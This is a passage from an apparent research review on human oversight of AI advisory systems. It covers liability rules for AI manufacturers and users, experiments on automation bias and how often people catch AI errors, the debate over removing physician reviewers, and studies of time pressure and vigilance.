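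In their medical example, the software predicts whether a patient has cancer, and the doctor's effort may reveal whether intensive treatment would help him if he had cancer. The patient gets the treatment if the software predicts cancer, unless the doctor has learned that the treatment would be useless. She can therefore veto a treatment but cannot order one after a negative prediction.

She also does not learn from her effort whether the prediction is correct. When she learns that treatment would be useless, she vetoes it whether or not the patient has cancer, so among positive predictions her catch rate equals her false override rate. Such a reviewer would normally lower accuracy whenever the system is right more often than wrong. She still helps here because her false overrides cancel only useless treatments.

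If the doctor judges the software's accuracy correctly, making her pay all the damages gives the best result. She bears the full cost of the harm her effort could prevent, so she makes the right amount of effort. The manufacturer pays no damages but still has reason to invest in accuracy, because each improvement lowers the doctor's expected damages and raises the price she will pay. As a monopolist selling to identical users, it collects that whole gain. Moving some liability to the manufacturer would only weaken the doctor's reason to check.

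The result changes if she overestimates the software's accuracy. If it is 90% accurate but she believes it is 95% accurate, she expects half as many errors as it makes and sees only half the benefit of checking. If she also pays only half the damages, she sees a quarter of the benefit.

Obidzinski and Oytana give two reasons why the manufacturer should sometimes share the liability. The first is that the manufacturer can exploit the operator's mistaken belief about the system's accuracy when choosing how accurate to make it. If her estimate rises faster than true accuracy, she overpays for improvements and the manufacturer invests too much. If her estimate rises more slowly, the manufacturer invests too little. Making the manufacturer pay part of the damages ties its profit more closely to the real error rate.

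The second reason is that sharing liability can increase the user's effort. Paying a smaller share directly leads her to check less, but the manufacturer may respond by making the software less accurate, which gives her more reason to check. Her effort increases only if this indirect effect outweighs the direct one.

The case for sharing liability, as far as accuracy is concerned, is clearest when users' beliefs about a system's accuracy rise faster than the accuracy itself, because sharing then curbs overinvestment. When beliefs rise more slowly, as seems more likely for very accurate systems, sharing has an ambiguous effect on accuracy. For example, someone who believes that a 90% accurate system is 95% accurate can raise her estimate by at most five points while the true figure rises by ten. The model is therefore least informative about the systems that people are most likely to trust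 too much.

### Negligence rules and inattentive users

*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) presents an earlier version of the model, in which the user either makes an effort of judgment at a fixed cost or makes none. If the user pays all the damages, bias always leads the manufacturer to invest too little. If the manufacturer pays them all, the user never makes the effort. A negligence rule avoids this trade-off by making the manufacturer pay all the damages if its software falls below a set standard of quality, and the user pay them all if the software meets it. This gives the manufacturer a reason to meet the standard, and the user still has a reason to make the effort.

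With the right standard, this generally gives the best possible result, but the regulator has to know what that standard is. If the standard is too high, the manufacturer may ignore it and accept liability, and users who expect this will stop checking. Courts may also struggle to tell whether a bad prediction came from careless development, poor training data or misuse. The 2025 paper adds that a minimum standard cannot stop a manufacturer from investing too much.

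Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, study systems that act on their own but sometimes need a person to take over, such as self-driving cars. The more situations the system handles alone, the less attentive people are and the more harm they do when they must intervene. The paper distinguishes "sophisticated" users, who know this about themselves, from "naive" users, who do not.

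In their numerical example, a quarter of users are naive. Without any automation, the total cost to society is 50 units per user. A system that needs a person 60% of the time lowers it to 41, and one that needs a person 20% of the time lowers it to 39. If the manufacturer pays no damages, it prefers to sell the less capable system. If it pays all damages and sells to everyone, it prefers the more capable one and earns a profit of 1. But it can earn 2 by raising the price to a level that only sophisticated users will pay, since naive users don't realise how much harm the system would save them. Naive users then go without, and by the example's figures the total cost is 48, which is higher than if the manufacturer paid no damages and sold the less capable system.

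In an extension of the model, users can choose to be more attentive, which takes effort. Bearing more of the liability makes them more attentive, but less so when the system is more autonomous. The threat of damages would therefore increase drivers' attention least in cars that seldom require them to intervene.

### Testing the assumptions

The 2025 model assumes that both parties can pay whatever they owe. When they cannot, the threat of damages deters them less, and it may also distort the choice between following a system and overriding it. Suppose wrongly following the system would cost an operator 900 units and wrongly overriding it would cost her 300. She would then override when the chance that the system is wrong exceeds 25%. If she has only 300 to lose, both mistakes cost her the same and that threshold rises to 50%. Obidzinski and Oytana cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found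 that manufacturers should sometimes cover what insolvent customers cannot pay. Insurance can cover the shortfall, but Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points to exclusions of generative AI from insurance cover in January 2026, which he believes leave AI providers with only their own capital to pay from.

The assumption of a single manufacturer matters more in the 2024 model than in the 2022 model. In the 2022 model, competition would change the price but hardly affect accuracy or effort. In the 2024 model, competing firms would make separate products for the two kinds of user, and naive users would get systems with too little autonomy. Chopard and Musy (2022), in *Market for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Compensation for Medical Errors*, model two producers, one selling the most accurate system and the other a cheaper, less accurate one. They find that both producers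 keep customers as long as some doctors use no AI.

The models also assume a lot of knowledge about accuracy. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that the judge interprets recommendations correctly. Obidzinski and Oytana allow the user to misjudge the system's accuracy, but their policymaker needs to know how wrong she is and how her belief changes as accuracy improves. They acknowledge that both probably vary between systems and settings. A national liability rule could not easily account for these differences.

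The most important assumption may be that courts cannot observe effort, because it rules out judging users by how carefully they checked. Chopard and Musy (2025), in *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, allow liability to depend on the user's fault. They find that producers and users both take the right amount of care when producers are strictly liable and users are liable only if at fault. Making the doctor alone liable has the same effect, which matches Obidzinski and Oytana's result for unbiased users.

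Records might reveal some of a doctor's effort, such as whether she opened a scan and spent four minutes on it, but not whether she was thinking about it. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) studies AI that acts as the doctor, where the hidden behaviour is the patient's, such as not taking a prescribed drug. He finds that the best liability rule depends on whether the records can separate the AI's errors from the patient's behaviour and the natural course of the disease. Developers can design those records as well as the AI's advice, so they may shape the evidence that courts later use against them.

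Greater AI accuracy does not necessarily justify more lenient liability rules. In *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, Mao, Huang and Shen (2026) model a doctor who chooses between standard care, her own judgment and an AI's recommendation. As the AI improves, the best level of liability for departing from standard care can fall steadily or rise before it falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is.

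### Predictions that data could check

The blame threshold implies that if an agency triples the penalty for wrong overrides and changes nothing else, staff should stop overriding when they put the chance that the system is wrong between 50% and 75%, and continue when they put it above 75%. Researchers could test this by recording staff's estimates before they decide.

A fixed burden on every override, such as a long form to fill in, should have a different effect. In McLaughlin and Spiess's version of this case, once the burden exceeds the harm from a mistake, people follow the system even when they know it is wrong. Checking whether people override when they are certain the system is wrong would therefore help to distinguish fear of blame from inconvenience.

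To test whether a recommendation acts as a default, researchers need to change the recommendation without changing the information behind it. McLaughlin and Spiess cite Alex Albright's study of bail decisions in Kentucky, which isolated the effect of recommendations on judges.

*Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) predicts that doctors will switch from AI-assisted to independent diagnosis once their share of liability passes a critical level. That level is lower when a mistake would do more damage and higher when independent diagnosis takes more effort. A consultation platform could test this by varying doctors' share of liability in its contracts. Obidzinski and Oytana's model implies that users will check less if the manufacturer takes on more liability and accuracy stays the same. A hospital might detect this by measuring how long its doctors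 spend on each scan.

Lawsuits provide much less evidence. In a policy brief that analyses 51 cases, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes case law on physical injuries from AI or software as sparse. The cases that reach court may also be unrepresentative, so counting lawsuits could make a worse system look safer. Stanford HAI suggests that a poor but opaque model may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm.

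## Experiments on whether people catch a system's errors

Laboratory experiments can supply the catch rate used in the models in the previous sections. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well doctors notice wrong answers in a task much like the stethoscope example. The researchers played 40 recorded heart sounds to 48 doctors and final-year medical students, who classified each sound as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Participants read beforehand that the AI had scored 96% in validation tests, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy was 90% on the first ten sounds, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and 0% on the last ten.

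Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the first block, where the AI made one error, they scored almost nine points lower than the AI would have alone. They must have wrongly overridden at least 9.5% of its correct recommendations, and about 21% if they all caught the error. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, and participants caught 58% of the errors. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than people who judged the sounds unaided.

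The unaided scores come from half of the participants, who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer and could then revise their own. This form of cognitive forcing, meant to make people think for themselves, did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, these participants scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so they must often have changed a right answer to a wrong one. With only 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, this is weak evidence that forcing does harm, but Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that it would help.

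After the session, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The participants who answered first also became less confident in their own unaided judgments, although those judgments were about as good as before.

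Some of this deference was reasonable given what the researchers had told them. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with a system that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent, she is right in only about 14% of the disagreements. The mistake was to keep believing the 96% figure. Such a doctor would disagree with the AI on two or three of the first ten sounds and eight of the last ten, a strong sign that something has changed.

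Few real systems fail so completely within 40 cases. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so they cannot tell how much of the result came from the mismatch. Every participant heard the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could also have affected the result.

### Training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material. Half of the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers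 put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave the doctors' reasoning an average score of 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with partly faulty advice. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the errors lowered diagnostic accuracy on the other three by about 29 percentage points. The effect on doctors who read the faulty advice may be larger, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model.

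However, the trial had no group without AI. Even if the errors misled nobody, part of the gap could be explained by doctors with faulty advice missing the help that the other group got. The trial also had no group without the course, so it shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable but not whether the training helped.

An earlier study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, found an even larger effect. Readers rated the images on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from a computer aid. When the suggestion was right, they gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When the researchers made it wrong, this fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among the very experienced. A wrong rating does not always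 mean a missed cancer, because the scale has several categories. The figures also do not show how the readers would have done without suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With only nine readers in the study, one or two unusually stubborn experts could have produced the unchanged count.

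Experience therefore seems to protect people who read images, though not much in the mammography study. This fits poorly with the evidence Zerilli and colleagues cite that experts are as susceptible as novices. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience in a task with heart sounds, but almost half of their participants had no professional experience.

### Biased advice on hiring and lending

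Some errors are unfair rather than inaccurate. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied these at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed.

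About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two systems equally, so the warning made no measurable difference. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead. The fair AI removed the gender preference but did not reduce the nationality bias.

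Yet participants did not follow either AI closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. People who mostly ignored the AI could still reproduce its bias, because a weak influence on each choice can change their choices on average.

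This experiment does not give a catch rate in the usual sense. In the researchers' tests, the generic models were about 91% to 92% accurate and the fair ones 84.5%, so a professional who overrode the generic AI to treat women fairly might have lowered her pay. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override.

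### Bad advice or automation?

Bad advice can mislead people whether it comes from a machine or a person. To show that automation adds to this effect, a researcher has to compare how people respond to the same advice from each.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would notice a wrong score. Each teacher saw one student's five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, with a suggested score of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, only one answer was correct, so the fair score was 2. Half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the score, and the rest read that an algorithm had.

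A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points off. In the harsh version, teachers' scores were on average 1.4 points from the fair score when the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points when it came from an algorithm. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap with a colleague's score. In the lenient version the gaps were 1.9 and 1.8 points, a difference that could easily be chance. Teachers left much of the error uncorrected in every version, and the AI label made this somewhat worse only when the suggested score was too low.

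Goulas and colleagues think the effect arises mostly because a harsh algorithm seems more competent. But teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague in both versions, which makes this explanation hard to accept as it stands. Teachers also gave these ratings after choosing a score, and may have adjusted the ratings to fit it. The effect seemed stronger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

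Some teachers may have had reasons for not simply counting correct answers. In comments at the end of the survey, several described allowing for illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life, which the "fair" score does not account for.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, also compared a machine's advice with a person's. They asked 292 people, mostly students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test, using short profiles of the pupils. Participants could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. The researchers chose the advice so that the two estimates for any pupil differed by at most two percentile points.

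Participants who had to submit the advice unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often, so human oversight increased uptake. They also stayed closer to the model's estimates than to the other person's, which suggests that automation itself had a small effect. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. They were least likely to change the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller corrections when they did.

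Participants had no way to recognise a large error, so this result is less perverse than it sounds. They saw only the pupil's profile, which was also the model's only input. If a pupil did far better than the profile suggested, the estimate would be badly wrong and still look sensible. Participants also got no feedback during the task. The experiment is therefore a good test of oversight by people without private information, but it offers little evidence about a benefits officer who has met the claimant. Its measure of uptake is also narrow, because participants had to choose between a model and another person and could not work without advice.

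The increase in uptake has parallels elsewhere. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a growing number of studies in which people feel more comfortable with AI when a person is involved. It warns that this comfort may be unwarranted if that person changes nothing, for example when patients trust a diagnosis more because a doctor has approved it.

### People who waste good advice

In other experiments, people make too little use of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 American doctors access to the language model GPT-4 while they worked through written cases. These doctors scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that the model alone scored 92%.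 The doctors using it may have scored lower because they asked it less useful questions than the researchers did, rather than because they saw the right answers and rejected them.

Radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues described earlier. The latest version of that study, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that radiologists performed better when they had background information about the patient. It concludes that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes with the AI, a hospital should usually give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

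*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident, but still moved too little towards its prediction. An interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy gives two possible reasons for moving too little. People may underestimate the AI's accuracy, or they may overestimate the quality of their own information. In the experiment, overconfidence in their own information explained most of the problem, so telling such people how accurate the AI is would help only a little.

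### Where people improve on the system

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* reports that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but the result depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. In experiments where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

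Cabrera and colleagues tested people on several tasks, using the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so together they did better than either did alone. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they improved but still did worse than the AI alone.

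The gain on birds is evidence that people usefully corrected the AI. They would have scored 73% by always following it and 81% by always ignoring it, so to reach 90% they must have been selective about when to follow it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. If so, oversight works best when the system is weaker than its overseer, but organisations have the least reason to buy a system in those cases.

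The type of task seemed to matter too. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or an image, although the gain could be due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

That last finding may depend on whether people could learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and finds that most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them which decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people got this feedback and worse results when they did not. The studies also differed in other ways, so feedback may not be the cause. Still, the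 meta-analysis probably describes newcomers to a system better than people who have used it for years and seen how their decisions turned out.

### The argument for removing the reviewer

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argued in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026 that people should perhaps stop reviewing a superior system's decisions if doing so makes the results worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing standard treatments and managing chronic diseases. It also claims that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together, so doctors who review the AI's decisions to correct its errors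 are likely to make its performance worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 doctors did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. It also describes a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

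Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim that doctors make AI perform worse on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone, which is weaker than finding that they did worse. Emanuel and his co-authors attribute the problem to algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts, and to the loss of skill among doctors who rely on AI. Sánchez describes one study of this loss, in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths during colonoscopy fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

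The argument for removing reviewers is partly right, since a more accurate system needs a more selective reviewer. But a doctor who is less accurate than a system on average can still improve its decisions if she overrides it only when her evidence is strong enough. The loss of 0.54 standard deviations is an average over experiments that differed greatly, and in nearly all of them people made the final decision no matter how weak their evidence was. That loss is at least as good a reason to limit what reviewers can override as it is to remove them.

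John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors have to be in the loop, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would not, but this does not show that a doctor would make fewer mistakes.

The physician Sumant Ranji makes a stronger reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. He objects that most of the evidence measures steps such as choosing tests or following guidelines, often with simulated patients, and that doing these steps better does not always make people healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. Clinicians used the AI in that trial, so it cannot show how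 the AI would have done without them. But the result is a reason to wait for trials that measure patients' health before removing the doctor.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that some recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, and that language models can still behave unpredictably. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

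### From the laboratory to ordinary work

The error rates in these experiments are far higher than most organisations would tolerate. The AI was wrong about 20 of the 40 heart sounds, the faulty-advice trial put errors into half the cases in one group, and every score the Greek teachers saw was wrong. Frequent errors may be easier to notice than rare ones, so the experiments may overstate how many errors people would catch at work. But someone who uses a system every day has more time to learn where it fails. The teachers' experiment also cannot provide a false override rate, because it contained no correct scores.

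Most of the tasks were also separated from the work that normally surrounds them. The doctors who judged heart sounds could not examine the patient, ask about breathlessness or order an ultrasound, so they had little of the private information that makes overriding worthwhile. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models and diagnosis uses fixed written cases or structured tasks rather than consultations that unfold over time. Real work also brings interruptions and deadlines, which may make checking harder.

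Participants had very little to lose from mistakes. Sele and Chugunova paid a bonus of at most 15 Swiss francs, and the Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. Nobody could lose a job or face a lawsuit, so the experiments leave out the fear of blame that can push people at work to defer to a system or override it.

Trials in real care avoid some of these problems, though they rarely plant errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

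In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Radiologists can therefore do better with AI than without it when screening real patients. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

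## Experiments on time pressure and sudden handover

To override a system successfully, a person must notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act before harm occurs. She may fail because she has too little time to check a single decision, has too many decisions to check in a shift, or has waited so long for a rare emergency that she reacts badly when it comes.

### Too little time for one decision

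In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with a timer set to a recommended 60 seconds per alien.

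Participants who saw the AI's advice along with the puzzle accepted 41% of its wrong or inferior recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. For participants who had to answer before seeing the advice, the rates were 36% and 44%, a smaller and less certain increase.

Accuracy fell much less than the catch rate. Choosing an inferior medicine earned half marks, and on that scoring, participants who saw the advice first scored 77% without the timer and 74% with it, while people with no AI fell from 66% to 51%. The AI alone scored 70%. The advice therefore helped more under time pressure, even though people checked it less well. Swaroop and colleagues did not measure how often participants rejected the best medicine, so the effect on false overrides is unknown.

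In their other experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute shifts with and without the timer, and the timer had no clear effect on how much bad advice they accepted. One likely reason is that people who had worked against the timer kept working faster once it was gone. If the same happens in offices, relaxing a target may not immediately bring back careful checking.

In one study of professionals, by contrast, time pressure did not change how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), 28 pathology staff estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The clinically important threshold was 25%, the level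 that a genetic test needs. Wrong advice moved an estimate from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time.

The countdown seemed to make these mistakes larger. In the overturned cases, the final estimates were 27.8 percentage points from the truth with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though 19 cases per condition is too few to be sure. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but it changed judgments about the 25% level for the worse 38 times and for the better only 29 times.

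### Whether pressure always increases deference

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestions when they had longer to make their final decision (*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*). Participants formed their own view before seeing the suggestion, and a person with little time to reconsider may simply keep her first answer.

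This suggests that people in a hurry stay close to whatever they saw or thought first, which is the AI's answer in some experiments and their own in others. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a fuller account of the pathology experiment, cites mixed evidence on whether time pressure strengthens it. In one study, people predicting students' performance stayed closer to an AI's figure when they had less time, but a study of shoppers' price judgments found no effect. Anchoring also does not explain why Swaroop and colleagues' participants seemed to accept slightly more bad advice under pressure even when they had given their own answer before seeing the AI's.

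Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, compared giving an aid's advice before and after participants' own inspection in a simulated luggage check. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray, either alone or with an aid of higher or lower reliability. When the advice came first, the shorter time lowered performance with or without the aid. When it came after the inspection, the shorter time lowered performance only among people without an aid. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

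Later papers draw different lessons from this work. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on a system when time is short. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) stress that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Both can be true, because someone who follows a system less often overall may still accept many of its errors.

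Salatino and colleagues ran an experiment with 36 military cadets and officers, who played drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. They expected time pressure to make participants rely on the AI and change their decisions. The type of scenario was the only factor they reported as affecting the share of attacks. Participants felt slightly less responsible when they had an AI's advice and when they had less time. But the share of attacks does not measure how often participants followed the AI or whether it was right, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against deference to the AI.

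How much a time limit matters also depends on how long the task takes. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* notes that people with no time limit usually take five or six seconds to decide whether two photographs show the same person. In one earlier study, accuracy was about 60% when the faces appeared for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% when they appeared for two seconds or longer, although other studies found that two seconds was still too short. Reported targets at passport control are 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, but the officer must fit every other check into the same time.

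### Advice that takes time to read

Explanations might help a hurried person spot errors, but reading them takes time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds and, according to Salatino and colleagues, detected fewer of the aid's errors. A more transparent aid improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

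An explanation can also take up time without improving the decision. In an experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on predictions more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy barely changed. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower to respond, and a reviewer with a queue would have to take that time from other cases.

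More time does not necessarily improve thinking either. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay defending a decision. Participants could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

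With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began without it. With 30 minutes, people who began without it did better, and those who had started with it remembered less of the documents. The extra 20 minutes hardly helped people who had the chatbot from the start. This suggests that a longer review helps mainly if the reviewer spends it on the evidence rather than the system's summary, though the experiment did not test whether people reject wrong advice.

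### Too many decisions and too few errors

Countdowns are a poor model of time pressure in most workplaces. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens they must assess, not from a clock on each one. Someone with a quota can skim ten easy cases and spend the time saved on a hard one, which a fixed countdown prevents.

But a quota still limits how many errors a reviewer can catch. Suppose she has an eight-hour shift to approve 400 outputs, which leaves 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can check only 96 of them, or 24%. Unless she has some way to tell which outputs look doubtful, she will on average catch no more than 24% of the errors, however skilled she is.

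According to AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, hospitals often introduce AI tools to reduce clinicians' workload, but the tools may do this only if clinicians review the output less carefully. AHRQ also warns that automation bias is a particular risk under time pressure or high workload, and that clinicians may become less vigilant if a system rarely makes mistakes. It bases these warnings more on research into other kinds of automation than on counts of missed errors in clinics.

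Rare errors are easier to miss even when the reviewer is fresh. In an experiment in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, half of the images contained a gun or a knife, a far higher share than any airport sees. The paper justifies this share by citing evidence that the proportion of bags with a weapon affects how readily people report one, but not how well they can tell a weapon from a harmless object.

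In signal detection theory, a system's low error rate raises how much evidence people want before they act but doesn't change their sensitivity. Some of this is sensible if all mistakes are equally harmful, because a reviewer should want stronger evidence before overriding a more accurate system. But missing a gun is much worse than opening a bag needlessly, so an airport should want its screeners to act on weaker evidence.

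How to improve a poor catch rate depends on its cause. If reviewers are demanding too much evidence before they override, a manager can tell them to stop more cases. If tiredness or boredom has made them worse at telling errors from right answers, the same instruction will lead them to catch more errors, but they will also override more right answers than alert reviewers would.

### Waiting for a rare emergency

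Vigilance tends to decline when people watch passively for long periods. Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour for a display on which very little happens. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, sees the same decline in the safety driver of the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The driver had been streaming a television show before the crash.

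Much of the experimental work on sudden handover concerns cars. In the industry's numbering, a Level 2 car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car lets the driver do something else, such as read, but she must take over when alerted. In a typical simulator study, the car drives itself until an alarm sounds, and the researchers measure the takeover time, usually from the alarm to the driver's first real movement of the wheel or brake pedal.

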